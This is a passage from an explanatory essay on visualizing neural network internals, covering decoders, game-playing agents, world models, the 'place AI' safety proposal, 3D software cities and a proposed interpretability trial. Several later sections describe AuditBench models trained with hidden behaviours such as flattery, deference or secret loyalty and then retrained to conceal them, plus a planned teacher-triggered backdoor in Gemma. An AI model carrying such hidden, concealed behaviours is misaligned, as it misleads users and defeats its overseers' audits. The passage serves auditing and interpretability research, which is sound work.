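| 2 | Full | 6 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Full | 42 | 0.99 |
| 4 | Full | 33 | 0.93 |
| 3 | No practice at redrawing the first grid | 22 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Different weights for each pass | 20 | 0.40 |

In the full version, the encoder and decoder were also trained to reproduce the first grid on their own, which taught the decoder to read the encoder's format. All the networks in the table predicted the final grid with at least 99% accuracy in training, but their intermediate states differed a lot in how readable they were.

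The order of learning also suggests that the networks used the intermediate grids. Across 15 networks, the decoded second grid became accurate an average of 5,533 training steps before the final grid, and the third grid 2,773 steps before it. Wichers and colleagues think the networks learned these grids first because predicting the final grid depended on them. But the method failed on a larger network trained on chess.

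### What a decoder can make up

A decoder can learn what scenes usually look like. If a robot's state records only that it is in a kitchen, a decoder trained on thousands of kitchens could still draw a sink, a window and four chairs, and a visitor could not tell that the state recorded none of them.

The Game of Life networks have a subtler version of this problem. The first grid determines all the later ones, so if the activations merely preserve the first grid, a powerful enough decoder could compute the second by itself. In one experiment, Wichers and colleagues retrained only the decoder so that its pictures would pass for real grids. The score rose from 0.15 to 0.71 for networks that had to fit three game steps into two passes. The pictures matched the true grids, so the decoder was not just making them look realistic, but it is unclear how much of the game it was computing. Networks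 with one-layer encoders and decoders scored 0.14 higher than those with three layers, which is reassuring because a single layer can't compute much.

Researchers have three main ways to answer the objection. They can test the decoder on scenes it has never seen, to check whether it has memorized its training scenes. They can keep the decoder simple, so that it can work out little on its own. They can also change the network and see whether its behaviour changes as the decoded scene would suggest. Only the last method addresses whether the network uses the information.

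Stary, Gaubil and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Multi-View Transformers*, used all three on DUSt3R, a network that takes two photographs of a scene and computes a 3D position for every pixel. DUSt3R cuts the photographs into patches and compares them over 12 blocks of layers. The researchers trained a separate decoder for each layer in these blocks and tested the decoders on 1,000 pairs of images from new scenes. Each decoder receives the activations of only one patch at a time, so it can't line up the second photograph with the first, which requires comparing many patches. If a patch from the second photograph appears in the right place, DUSt3R must have done most of the alignment before the decoder received the activations.

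As a viewer steps through the layers, the patches of the second photograph move towards their correct positions in space. For two overlapping pictures of a hydrant, the rotation is correct after the first block. Two pictures of similar chairs from nearly opposite sides take several blocks, and two opposing views of a tree stump never line up. In the decoded scenes, layers that compare the two photographs pull matching patches together but bend the second view out of shape, and layers that work within one photograph straighten it again.

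Stary and colleagues then tested whether a few patches might have stored the camera's overall position, since four of the 12 attention heads in the second block attended to the same few patches almost regardless of the input. When they blocked this attention, DUSt3R still aligned the photographs correctly, which counts against the idea. A weakness of their method is that some of the scenes' tidiness may come from the five-layer decoders, since simpler, linear decoders produced much messier scenes.

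### Marking what a game-playing network sees

A designer can avoid the decoder problem by leaving the real scene as it is and marking what the network responds to. Researchers did this in 2020 with a convolutional network that plays CoinRun, a 2D platform game in which the player dodges saws and enemies to reach a coin. For each frame, the network outputs an action and an estimate of its chance of finishing the level. The researchers grouped the channels of one hidden layer into a few features and found that many of them corresponded to objects such as coins, saws and enemies. They then marked the parts of the game screen that were raising or lowering the estimate, using a different colour for each feature.

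The network failed about one level in 200, and the display usually helped explain why. In one case, an enemy moved in front of a saw while the player was in mid-air. Because the network has no memory, it steered the player towards the hidden saw, which reappeared too late to avoid. In another level, the network's estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because it misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin.

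To test their interpretation of the features, the researchers edited the weights to make the network blind to particular objects and ran each version on 10,000 levels.

| Levels failed because of | A saw | An enemy moving left | An enemy moving right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Edited to ignore saws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

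The edits mostly had the intended effect, which is good evidence that the features do what their labels suggest. But when the researchers made the saws invisible in the game itself, the original network hit a saw in 32.2% of levels. The edited network hit saws less often than that, so it must have had other ways of detecting them that the display had missed.

A display like this may also depend on how varied the training levels were. A network trained on only 100 levels completed fewer than two thirds of new ones, and its features often responded to irrelevant background objects. Two researchers rated the features of several networks and found far more features interpretable in those trained on 100,000 levels, though they describe the ratings as subjective and noisy.

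### A memory that may not contain a map

The CoinRun network reacts only to the current frame. Jaunet (2022), in *Deep Learning Interpretability with Visual Analytics*, studied an agent that needs memory. The agent must collect four items in a fixed order as it moves through a simulated 3D maze in ViZDoom, a research platform based on the game Doom. It sees only what is in front of it and carries a memory of 128 numbers from one step to the next.

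Jaunet drew the numbers in this memory as a flat heatmap, with a row for each number and a column for each step, next to the agent's view and its path on a floor plan. Three experts, one of whom had built the agent, explored the display for 35 minutes each. If the memory holds a map of the maze, as one might expect, a designer could instead render it as rooms and corridors.

The experts found numbers in the agent's memory that behaved like switches. One seemed to change when the agent first saw the green armour, but after checking other episodes, an expert concluded that red armour could trigger it too. Another expert noticed that the agent had walked into the same dead end twice, and inferred that it hadn't remembered the first visit. The experts concluded that the memory records which items the agent has collected, not where everything is.

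Their conclusion is a hypothesis based on a few episodes, but if they are right, a maze decoded from these numbers would be mostly made up, and a checklist would be more accurate. Jaunet did test another hypothesis, that much of the memory is unnecessary. In a simpler task, he set the less active half of an agent's 512 numbers to zero, and the agent survived for 494 steps on average, compared with 504 before.

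### Editing a predicted world

Editing a decoded scene and having the network respond is harder than viewing the scene. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) tested such edits on three world models (DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM) in CoinRun and two other environments. These models predict each frame from their earlier predictions, so an error can grow and a correction can fade.

Each model first predicted four steps on its own. The researchers then corrected it once by replacing some of its activations with those it would have computed from the real game. In one CoinRun example with STORM, this raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy had fallen to 70.0%, compared with 61.3% without the correction. The average gain across all the CoinRun tests with STORM was smaller, at 6.2 percentage points at first and 3.4 over the next eight steps.

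This correction requires knowing the right activations in advance. A visitor who drags a wall in a decoded scene doesn't know them, so the software would have to work out which activations to change. Yao and colleagues tried ten methods that calculate a correction from earlier examples, and most had little effect. Of 90 combinations of method, model and environment, 25 helped on the data used to tune them but did harm on new data.

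They also found that an edit carries forward in DreamerV3 mainly through a hidden memory that the model updates at every step. DIAMOND has no such memory and bases each prediction on the last four frames, so the frames it generates also serve as its memory. Those frames still don't show how the model computes the next one.

### A correct picture with a wrong future

A decoder can also draw the present correctly while the model is wrong about what happens next. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a world model faithful if its state preserves all the information about the environment and it satisfies

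> f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

Here s is the state of the environment and a is an action. The function f gives the environment's real next state, r turns a state into the network's activations, and f̂ is the network's prediction of its next activations. Encoding the current state and then predicting should give the same activations as encoding the real next state.

For example, suppose an object at position 2 moves 1 unit per step, and the network stores its position and speed doubled, as (4, 2). After one step the object is at position 3, so a faithful network should predict (6, 2). If it predicts (5, 2), a decoder that halves the numbers will draw the object in the right place at first, but at 2.5 instead of 3 after the step.

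Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested DreamerV3 and two other designs on three simple physics tasks, including a cart with a swinging pole. Some models earned high scores, but none did its task by faithfully predicting the environment. In the cart task, the predictions of models trained on images diverged from the real motion within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. Decoders usually recovered positions well but were less accurate for speeds, especially in models trained on images. A still scene would show positions but not speeds, so it would make these models look better than they are.

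### Has anyone walked through one?

Nobody seems to have built a scene that lets a person walk through the decoded memory of a game-playing agent or a video model like Genie. Researchers who reconstruct 3D scenes from photographs have come closer.

*Déjà View* (Burzio, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) presents a network that applies the same block of layers up to 16 times, improving its estimate of the scene with each pass. The paper's web page has an interactive 3D viewer with a slider for the passes. As the user moves the slider to later passes, the decoded surfaces get sharper and the estimated camera positions more accurate, with colours showing the remaining error. The user can watch the estimate develop but can't change it and see what follows.

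*Continuous 3D Perception Model with Persistent State* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that builds up a description of a scene, called the state, as photographs arrive. The state is always 768 lists of 768 numbers, or 589,824 in total. A user can place a virtual camera anywhere in the scene, and the network reads the state, without changing it, to produce a 3D position and a colour for every pixel in the camera's view. Moving the camera a little at a time would let the user walk through the scene as the network represents it.

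Wang and colleagues trained the network to fill in places that no photograph shows. They call a view of such a place "hallucinated" and put a blue border around it in their diagram. Without the border, a visitor couldn't tell whether a chair came from the photographs or the network had guessed it. Someone could check by removing every photograph that shows the chair, rebuilding the state and looking again. If the chair is still there, the network guessed it.

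## The proposal to turn a language model into a place

Wang and colleagues' network builds a scene from a few photographs, and a visitor can walk through it. In 2025 a writer who posts as ank on the forum LessWrong proposed opening up a whole language model in a similar way and called the idea "place AI". Ank's *Places of Loving Grace*, a page of short posts with readers' replies, compares the model to a library and the chatbot to a librarian who reads out short quotes but lets nobody in. An AI agent, a program that carries out a task of many steps without a person directing each one, is like a librarian who also comes to your house and moves things around. A game like the Sims or GTA would open the library to everyone, and people would be the only agents in it.

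The motive is safety. In *Artificial Static Place Intelligence*, ank argues that even a perfectly well-meaning superintelligent agent would make mistakes, because nobody can predict the long-term consequences of an action. One person's mistakes are slow, and small compared with humanity, but an agent spread across the internet could make a catastrophic one in an instant. A place can't make that kind of mistake because it takes no actions.

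The idea drew little discussion, and ank complained that many of the posts got no attention or negative votes. One reader, daijin, replied that the library was a collection of human writings, useful because human authors seldom make things up the way chatbots do, but that "wrapping some fake grass around it" would solve nothing. The objection to the scenery is fair, but the bigger problem with the library comparison is that a model's weights aren't a collection of documents. Models can recite some passages from their training text, but a visitor would have no more reason to trust a page found in this library than a chatbot's answer.

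Nobody seems to have built a prototype. A later essay that develops ank's ideas, *How to make AI globally safe forever*, links to mock-ups of one application and lists a first prototype among the things still to do.

### From monkey to banana

ank suggests making a language model from a giant heap of rubbish. The maker throws out the duplicates, so that one banana peel stands for all of them, then puts related items close together and draws arrows between them. The player answers a prompt by moving. A player standing next to a monkey sees many items, and the closest is a pair of chewing lips. Stepping over to the lips makes the prompt "monkey chews". Now the closest item is a banana. An apple is a bit farther away, and an old tyre is on the horizon because monkeys rarely chew tyres.

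One commenter gathered that the player's choices somehow make the model run, but couldn't see how the game would work. They asked for an explanation from basic principles instead of an example. The reply was about simulated worlds with billions of people and didn't give any rules for the game.

The rules matter because the example could describe two very different games. In one, the map is fixed, with one object per token and one arrow for each ordered pair. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so this map would need

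> 50,257² ≈ 2.5 billion arrows

which would fit on a laptop. But the things near "chews" would then be the same for everyone. A player who came from "dog" would find the banana just as close as a player who came from "monkey". This is a bigram model, which predicts each word only from the word before it, and it soon loses track of what it is writing about.

GPT-2's weights contain no such arrows. Like Bycroft's letter-sorting model, it computes its scores for the next token from all the tokens so far. In the second game, therefore, the player's surroundings depend on the whole route, and every different text needs a place of its own. The number of possible ten-token texts is

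> 50,257¹⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷

At one cubic metre each, these places would fill a cube half a light year on a side. Most of them are gibberish, but even with only ten sensible continuations at each step, ten steps lead to 10 billion places. The software therefore has to compute each place when the player gets there. The walk is then ordinary text generation, except that a person, rather than a program, picks each token.

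A place computed in this way can have a reasonable layout. Suppose the game puts each token at a distance in metres of

> distance = −ln(probability)

*First Cloth* (2026), a record of the first test of a writing tool called coloom, gives real numbers to try this on. The prompt was "The two of them sat at the loom, human and machine," and the model was a base version of GPT-4, which continues text and has no training as a chatbot. These were its five likeliest next tokens:

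| Next token | Probability | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| working | 15.3% | 1.88 m |
| and | 9.2% | 2.39 m |
| weaving | 5.6% | 2.88 m |
| the | 3.5% | 3.35 m |
| their | 2.8% | 3.58 m |

The probabilities of all tokens add up to 1, so no more than 20 tokens can be within three metres of the player. Only an object's distance from the player has meaning, so the game can put objects in any direction and avoids the distortions of an embedding map.

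The table also shows two difficulties. Three of the five tokens are "and", "the" and "their", which don't look like anything, so the player would have to read labels. The five tokens together also have only 36% of the probability. The tool generated two continuations. One began with "working" and became a romance. The other became a story about a boy whose loom grows into a computer, but it began with "as", which was not in the top five, so a player who could see only the five nearest objects would have missed it.

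### The Multiversal Typewriter and Loom

The most practical part of the proposal is the "Multiversal Typewriter", which shows a writer many possible continuations as 3D objects with subtitles. *How to make AI globally safe forever* describes a version in which the writer stands on a mountain with paths leading down and sees the ten most likely next tokens, the ten most likely after each of those, and so on. Three levels make 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 objects. To find them, the model has to process 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 texts, which is quite feasible.

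People have used two-dimensional versions of this for years. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes a writing tool for GPT-3 that keeps alternative continuations as branches of a tree. The public version, *loom*, by socketteer, lets the user expand, edit and rearrange the branches, or step through the alternatives to any token. Another mode plots likely continuations as blocks. The user can click on a block to zoom in, then plot what might come next, which is the monkey walk in two dimensions. *generAItor* (Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues) presents a tree of candidate outputs as a way to explain and adapt a language model.

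Reynolds and McDonell had only five testers, who wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages with GPT-3. Three reported a creative freedom they had never imagined, but the practical lessons are more useful to anyone who wants to build the Typewriter. The trees soon became too large to navigate from branch to branch, so the developers added search, bookmarks and chapters. Branching at regular intervals also worked badly, because the model often gives one token a probability above 99%, and forcing an alternative there produces nonsense. One solution is to draw different tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 30%, "working", "and" and "weaving" would be enough after the sentence about the loom, while a token with a probability of 99% would need no alternatives.

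Reynolds and McDonell also noticed that when generating text was easy and editing it was hard, people became passive and relied almost entirely on the model. That is a problem for ank's promise that text written with the Typewriter will "finally truly be yours". A player who always steps to the nearest object produces the same text the model would generate alone if set to always take its top choice.

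A third dimension would probably add little. Depth helped McGuffin and colleagues' participants follow links through a tangled graph, but a designer can always draw a tree on a flat page without any lines crossing.

The Typewriter also leaves the model's activations hidden and shows only its output, though in more detail than a chatbot does. Other suggestions in *How to make AI globally safe forever* come closer to showing the inside. One is a haunted art gallery of the concepts in an image generator, with a monster to attract YouTube viewers. Another is a spiral staircase of numbers, with 11, 21 and 31 directly above 1, based on a finding that the essay credits to the physicist Max Tegmark. The staircase is a good idea because it starts from a shape in the model's activations. But the similar curve that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku needed six dimensions, so a staircase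 would be a simplification, and most of what a model represents has no known shape to build.

### Is a static model safe?

ank replied to daijin that static models are "by definition safe" because a model is just a geometric shape, like a statue, though people can make it unsafe. *Effective Utopia & Startup Ways There* adds that a static place has no goals, just as the Earth has none. To judge this argument, it helps to consider separately the stored weights, the program that runs them, and whoever decides what to do with the results.

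How dangerous a model's weights are depends on what the model can do when someone runs it and on who can get a copy. The stored weights are a file that does nothing on a disk, but the agents that ank wants to ban run on the same kind of file, and their weights normally stay fixed while they work. If being static made a model safe, those agents would be safe too.

A place that responds to the player needs a running program. The commenter who had asked about the rules also asked how a static place could be useful, picturing a garden with rigid grass and water that doesn't flow. In reply, ank compared the place to a stack of film frames, where each moment is stored as its own 3D shape and the visitor creates the movement by going from one to the next. This works for a recording because all the frames already exist, but a program has to compute a language model's next frame before anyone can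 visit it.

*How to make AI globally safe forever* accepts that a model is static only while nobody is running it. It proposes converting the model into a 3D map that can't predict tokens, so that the map is useless to AI agents and as safe as a video game. This may be right, but the map couldn't support the monkey walk or the Typewriter, which both depend on predictions. The essay suggests rebuilding the predictions from simple algorithms that people can understand. Interpretability researchers would welcome this, but nobody knows how to do it for a large language model.

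A running model that only displays possible next words can't delete a file or send an email. It can still influence the player, because it determines which words are close and which are over the horizon. Someone could also turn it into an agent with a short loop that generates text and passes any finished commands to a computer. To prevent this, ank separately proposes controls on which models a graphics chip will run. If those controls worked, the safety would come from them, and they would work just as well for a model without a 3D world.

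If a person has to pick every token, the model can't carry out a long plan unattended, and the person can stop at any word. This protects against an agent that acts faster than anyone can follow, but not against a player who wants to do harm or doesn't understand what they are writing. A line of code that wipes a disk consists of ordinary tokens, each of which can look like a sensible next step.

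It is also very slow. At two seconds per choice, a player produces 30 tokens a minute, or about 22 English words, while an ordinary typist types around 40. An agent might use a million tokens on a long programming job, which would take the player 69 eight-hour days. The player could skip tokens the model is almost sure of, and the essay proposes letting the place type the boring passages by itself. But each shortcut gives some of the choices back to the model, and a player who approves a page at a time is doing much the same as someone who checks a chatbot's answers.

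ank's own rule is less strict and would outlaw only agents that run for more than a few minutes. A person could also approve actions instead of words, such as each command before the computer runs it. This would keep much of the protection with a small fraction of the effort, and a plain text window would be enough.

### The case for letting more people in

ank's posts also make a better argument, which doesn't depend on models being static. Companies trained language models on the writing of a very large number of people, and many more now live with the results, but few look inside one. A chat window shows only how a model responds to the prompts people think to try. Features and activations can show what it represents while it answers, including things its answer leaves out. People who have to rely on a model have good reason to want someone other than its maker to check this.

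A wider public could also contribute knowledge that researchers lack. Programs can now label features for little money, but the labels are often wrong. A midwife or a Welsh speaker might notice a mistake that an engineer and the language model that wrote the label would both miss. Volunteers have already tested such labels with their own sentences in Neuronpedia's game.

To explain why the interface matters, ank compares chatbots to the command line, where people had to type instructions, and agents to scripts that ran a list of commands. ank argues that computers became popular once they had windows and icons, and that a 3D world could do the same for language models. However, the programmers who drew an icon for a folder knew what a folder was because they had designed it. Nobody has a comparable inventory of what is in a language model, so a designer doesn't yet know what most of the icons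 should stand for.

Public access also depends more on permission than on graphics. Anyone with the right hardware can study an open-weight model, and Neuronpedia lets people without that hardware search and steer some of these models in a browser. For a closed model, the company has to provide the activations. It may hesitate because someone who can change activations may be able to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. The company could let visitors view activations without changing them, but then visitors couldn't test whether a feature's effect matches its label.

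## What a useful 3D interface would need

Like a neural network, a computer program has no natural shape. Its source code is a set of text files, and nothing in them determines where one part should go relative to another. Software engineers have still been drawing programs as cities since Knight and Munro introduced the idea in 1999. They have tested these cities better than most people who build 3D views of neural networks have tested theirs, so their results are a good guide to what such a view would need.

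### Cities made of code

CodeCity, the best-known software city, draws programs made of classes, which bundle stored values (attributes) with procedures (methods). Each class is a building, and each package of classes is a district. More methods make a building taller, more attributes make it wider, and more lines of code make it bluer.

In *Software Systems as Cities*, Wettel, Lanza and Robbes (2011) asked 41 people, about half of them from industry, questions about one of two Java programs, the larger of which had 4,656 classes. Twenty-two people used CodeCity, and the other 19 used Eclipse, a standard programming environment, with a spreadsheet of the same measurements. The CodeCity users scored 24% higher (5.97 out of 8, against 4.80) and took 12% less time.

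CodeCity helped most with questions that needed an overview. One such question was how many classes a change to a particular class could affect, and where in the program they were. For the larger program, CodeCity users averaged 0.54 of a point on this question and Eclipse users averaged 0.04. The spreadsheet was about as good as CodeCity for finding the classes with the most methods, and slightly faster.

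These totals cover eight of the ten tasks. They leave out a written overview of the program's design problems and a search for the three classes with the longest methods on average. Nineteen of the 22 CodeCity users scored zero on the search, while 15 of the 19 others got it completely right. Wettel and colleagues dropped the search because it required advanced CodeCity features they hadn't taught. The lack of training explains the failure, but the users' inability to answer the question with CodeCity is still a result. With the search included, CodeCity users average 6.03 out of 9 and the others 5.66, so CodeCity's lead shrinks from 24% to about 6%, and the time saved from 12% to about 3%.

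We also can't tell from the experiment whether the third dimension helped, because the comparison group had no picture at all. Cornelissen, Zaidman and van Deursen gave one group Eclipse alone and another Eclipse with EXTRAVIS, which draws a running program as flat diagrams. The diagrams raised correctness by 43% and cut the time by 22%. The two studies used different questions, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but flat pictures can also produce large gains.

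### The same city on a screen and in a headset

Romano, Capece and colleagues repeated the CodeCity experiment with 42 students and the smaller program, and added a headset (*On the use of virtual reality in software visualization*, 2019). They trained every group, whereas Wettel's team had trained only the CodeCity users.

| | Eclipse | City on a screen | City in a headset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
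| Students | 13 | 12 | 17 |
| Average score, out of 8 | 4.75 | 6.18 | 5.79 |
| Average time | 43 min | 38 min | 27 min |

Both cities led to significantly better answers than Eclipse. The headset users were significantly faster than the screen users, but no more accurate.

*CodeCity* (Moreno-Lumbreras, Minelli and colleagues, 2023) also found that people worked faster in a headset. It compared the same web-based city on a screen and in a headset, first with 24 people and then with 26 others. In the first experiment, headset users took 1 minute 8 seconds per task and screen users took 2 minutes 20 seconds. In the second, headset users took 1 minute 24 seconds and screen users took 2 minutes 16 seconds. The screen version's controls may explain part of the difference, since several people struggled to move around with the keyboard.

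Accuracy depended on details of the design. In the first experiment, headset users were worse than screen users at naming the exact top three files on a given measure, and people complained that buildings hid one another. The researchers then added a practice scene, shrank the city and moved it closer. In the second experiment, headset users were more accurate than screen users on most tasks. A sortable table could answer most of these questions in seconds. It could also find the most active feature in a neural network, so that would be a poor task to give people in a 3D interface.

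A fairer test of 3D compares it with good flat charts. Moreno-Lumbreras and Izquierdo-Cortázar (2021) published a plan for such a test, *To VR or not to VR*, before collecting any data. At least 30 people would see similar measurements on commercial web dashboards and as 3D charts in a virtual museum, in random order. *Software development metrics* (Moreno-Lumbreras, Robles and Izquierdo-Cortázar, 2024) reported the results. The two were equally effective in most cases, but the headset was faster for complex questions that involved several connected charts.

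### Asking the city for directions

*A Chat Assistant for Software Exploration in a 3D Software Visualization* (Hansen, Issa and Hasselbring, 2026) describes adding a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to ExplorViz, a software city that runs in a browser. A user can ask what a district does, and the assistant answers, moves the camera to the district and highlights it.

Eleven people, mostly computer science students, tried the assistant on a small sample program. It found and highlighted all six classes of a certain kind, and everyone preferred asking it to do this over doing it by hand. It did worse when people asked it to rearrange the program. Those results averaged 3.0 out of 5 for matching what people wanted, and when one participant asked for a different layout, the assistant chose a setting that didn't exist.

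The participants always did a task by hand before asking the assistant, so practice may have affected their ratings. They rated its explanation of one package 4.55 out of 5 for correctness, although two noted that they couldn't really judge it. The study had no flat version to compare against, and a chat assistant could highlight items on a flat page just as easily.

The assistant worked from a list of the city's objects and their identifiers, and could take a screenshot if needed. A list suits language models because they have a poor sense of space, according to *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (Brossier, Isenberg and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 48 systems. This is probably less true of the newest models. But Hansen and colleagues left the connections between classes out of the list because there was too much data, and in a neural network the connections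 are often what a user most needs to ask about.

### Five requirements

These experiments, together with the attempts to draw neural networks, suggest five requirements.

1. *Each object should stand for something meaningful.* A building in CodeCity is a class, which programmers already name and edit. The nearest equivalent in a network is a feature whose label has survived an intervention. The software should store the test result with each label and draw untested features differently, for instance in grey.
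2. *The layout should show where it is wrong.* CodeCity's districts follow the program's own packages, but a map of features depends on a projection. For each feature, the software can find its ten nearest neighbours in the model and count how many are also among its ten nearest on the map. If only four are, it can mark the feature as 40% reliable and draw lines to the six that are missing.
3. *Detail should appear as the user approaches.* From a distance, the user should see a few dozen named groups. Moving closer should reveal the features in a group, then the texts that activate one of them. A search box should lead straight to any feature.
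4. *Interventions should take effect quickly.* The user should be able to suppress or strengthen a feature and see the model's output change before forgetting what they expected. An undo button and a log of every change make it possible to repeat an experiment.
5. *The task should have a checkable answer.* Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability claims that others can reproduce and prove wrong. A game can meet this standard if its designers plant something in the model and know what it is.

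### One design, worked through

A designer can plant the secret using a method from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. They planted each behaviour by training some models on example conversations and others on invented documents that describe it. Many of the models revealed their behaviour when asked directly, so the researchers trained them again to conceal it.

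Suppose a designer takes Gemma 2 2B, a small open model that already has sparse autoencoders, and trains it to accept false statements from anyone who mentions being a teacher but still correct everyone else. The designer picks 1,000 features from each of four layers and shows each layer as a floor of a building. A single projection of all 4,000 feature directions sets the positions, so similar features on different floors are roughly above one another. Lines between floors show which features influence which on the current message.

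An investigation might go like this:

1. The participant reads 200 messages that contain false statements, with the model's replies, and notices that it accepts some and corrects others.
2. They select the accepted messages. The features that are more active on these light up, including a group about schools on the lowest floor.
3. They follow the lines from this group to a feature on the third floor that seems to concern agreeing with people.
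4. They suppress the school group and run the messages again. The model now corrects most of the statements.
5. They replace "teacher" with "nurse" in a few new messages to see how specific the behaviour is, then write down their answer.

As with Perturber, playing produces a guess, which the participant then measures on new messages.

The flat version shows the same four maps side by side, with the same lines, labels and controls. Both versions need a list of features sorted by how much their activity differs between accepted and corrected messages. The school features would appear near the top of that list, so users could find them without a map. The stacked floors can therefore help mainly with the third step, where they are also most likely to help because people follow links more accurately in 3D.

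Before recruiting anyone, the designer has to check that the secret can be found among the 4,000 features. Suppressing some of them should remove the behaviour, and suppressing others at random should not. The extra training may have changed the model in ways that the old autoencoders don't capture, in which case the designer must train new ones.

### Time and drawing budgets

Interface designers commonly use three response-time limits popularized by Jakob Nielsen. A response within 0.1 seconds feels immediate, one within a second doesn't interrupt the user's thinking, and after about ten seconds people's attention wanders. For headsets, developers usually aim for less than 20 milliseconds between a head movement and the matching change in the picture, because longer delays can make people sick. A headset that shows 90 pictures a second leaves about 11 milliseconds to draw each one for both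 eyes.

The model's own speed is easy to estimate. Gemma 2 2B has about 2.6 billion parameters, and each parameter takes about two operations per token. For a message of 100 tokens, that makes

> 2 × 2.6 billion × 100 = 520 billion operations

A graphics card that manages 50 trillion operations a second needs about 10 milliseconds for this. Writing a reply is slower, because the card has to read all the weights again for each new token. At 16 bits per weight, the weights take up 5.2 gigabytes, and a card that reads 1,000 gigabytes a second needs about 5 milliseconds to read them.

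| What the user does | Limit | Estimate for this design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turns their head in a headset | 20 ms | One new picture every 11 ms |
| Suppresses a feature and looks at the next-token scores | 0.1 s | 0.01 s |
| Waits for a new reply of 60 tokens | 1 s | 0.3 s |
| Reruns 200 messages of 50 tokens each | 10 s | 1 s, plus the replies |

These times are best cases. Real software might take several times as long, which would still be acceptable. The drawing program must not wait for the model, because 10 milliseconds of calculation would use up nearly all the time available for one frame. The two should run separately, with the scene showing the last known activations until new ones arrive. A model a hundred times as large wouldn't fit in the same card's memory, and even if it did, it would need a second per message.

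A standalone headset can also draw 4,000 features. If each is a cube, which has 12 triangles, the scene needs 48,000 triangles, well below the limit of about a million that developers typically plan for. Developers also try to keep to a few hundred drawing commands per frame. One command per feature would exceed that limit, but a graphics processor can draw thousands of copies of a shape with a single command.

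Lines and text are harder. Neighbouring floors have 3 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 3 million possible links between them, so the scene should draw only the strongest 20 or so for the selected feature. On a Meta Quest 3, which shows about 25 pixels per degree of vision, a letter 20 pixels high covers 0.8 degrees, or 2.8 centimetres at a distance of two metres and 14 centimetres at ten. Nobody could read 1,000 labels of that size at once. If each floor is sorted into 32 groups of about 32 features, a user never has to look through more than a few dozen labels at a time.

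### A trial with three arms

A trial of this design could randomly assign people to the flat version or the 3D version, both on an ordinary monitor. In the study by Romano and colleagues, people who viewed the city on a screen were as accurate as those who used a headset, and leaving out the headset removes a source of discomfort and novelty. In a third arm, an AI agent would work alone, without a picture, accessing the same data and controls through text commands.

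Much of Wettel and colleagues' advice for such experiments applies here. All participants should get the same data and training in their tool, and some tasks should be ones where the new tool isn't expected to do better. The graders shouldn't know which version an answer came from. Everyone, including the agent, should give a single answer. Sheshadri and colleagues let their agent make ten guesses and counted a success if any was right, which makes the task easier.

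The designers should use a pilot study to find secrets that about half the people with the flat version discover. If almost everyone succeeds just by chatting with the model, a better view can't help. Suppose the trial should be able to detect a rise in success from 50% to 70%. With a 5% two-sided test and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the number of people per arm is

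> n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3))² / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 93

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the 0.6 is the average of the two success rates. The two human arms need 186 people, 93 in each. Feijoo-Garcia and colleagues' comparison of a headset with a laptop had fewer than a third as many per arm. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take about 388 people per arm.

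Using three secrets, with 31 people per arm on each, would keep the result from depending entirely on one secret. The agent can also make 93 attempts, but these would be repeated runs of one system and would provide little evidence about other agents. Its success rate would still help show whether either human arm finds secrets that a cheap automatic search misses.

### Who would use it?

AI agents already label features and revise the labels, and they now investigate whole models. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, as their agent. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most tests it had one additional tool. They ran 16 attempts on each of 56 models, or 896 attempts per tool, far more than would be practical in a study with human participants.

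| Additional tool | Hidden behaviour found |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI writes many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second AI sets up many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second AI writes many openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Conversations from Petri, an auditing agent released in 2025 | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

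The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders gave the agent little benefit on any type of model. Some other internal tools helped it find behaviours planted through documents, but helped much less with those planted through conversations. Petri's conversations lowered the overall rate at which the agent identified behaviours, but they helped with undue deference to users. The agent identified that behaviour in 41 of 64 attempts with them and 17 without.

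These results could mean that human inspection is becoming a minor way to learn about models. Agents can try thousands of prompts without getting tired, and they don't need a scene to walk through. Agents more capable than Haiku 4.5 would probably find more of the secrets. If features didn't help the agent much, a view of features may not help people much either. Sending the model a few thousand messages from imaginary users might be an easier way to find the teacher secret.

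The opposite view is that people need evidence they can understand because agents do so much of the work. Even with its best tool, the agent missed the behaviour in 42% of attempts. Sheshadri and colleagues found that when useful evidence was available, the agent sometimes used the tool too little, failed to separate the evidence from noise, or drew the wrong hypothesis from it. A person who could see the same evidence might catch some of these mistakes. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of interpretability, and a fluent report from an agent could easily produce it.

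The second view is the better reason to build an interface, but it changes what the interface should do. A person checking a report doesn't need to search 4,000 features, because the report already lists the ones that matter. The trial could test this with a second task, in which people decide which of 20 agent reports to believe, when half are wrong. Counting the false reports they reject and the true ones they accept would show whether the interface helps them check the reports or only makes the reports more convincing. A second AI agent should do the same task for comparison.

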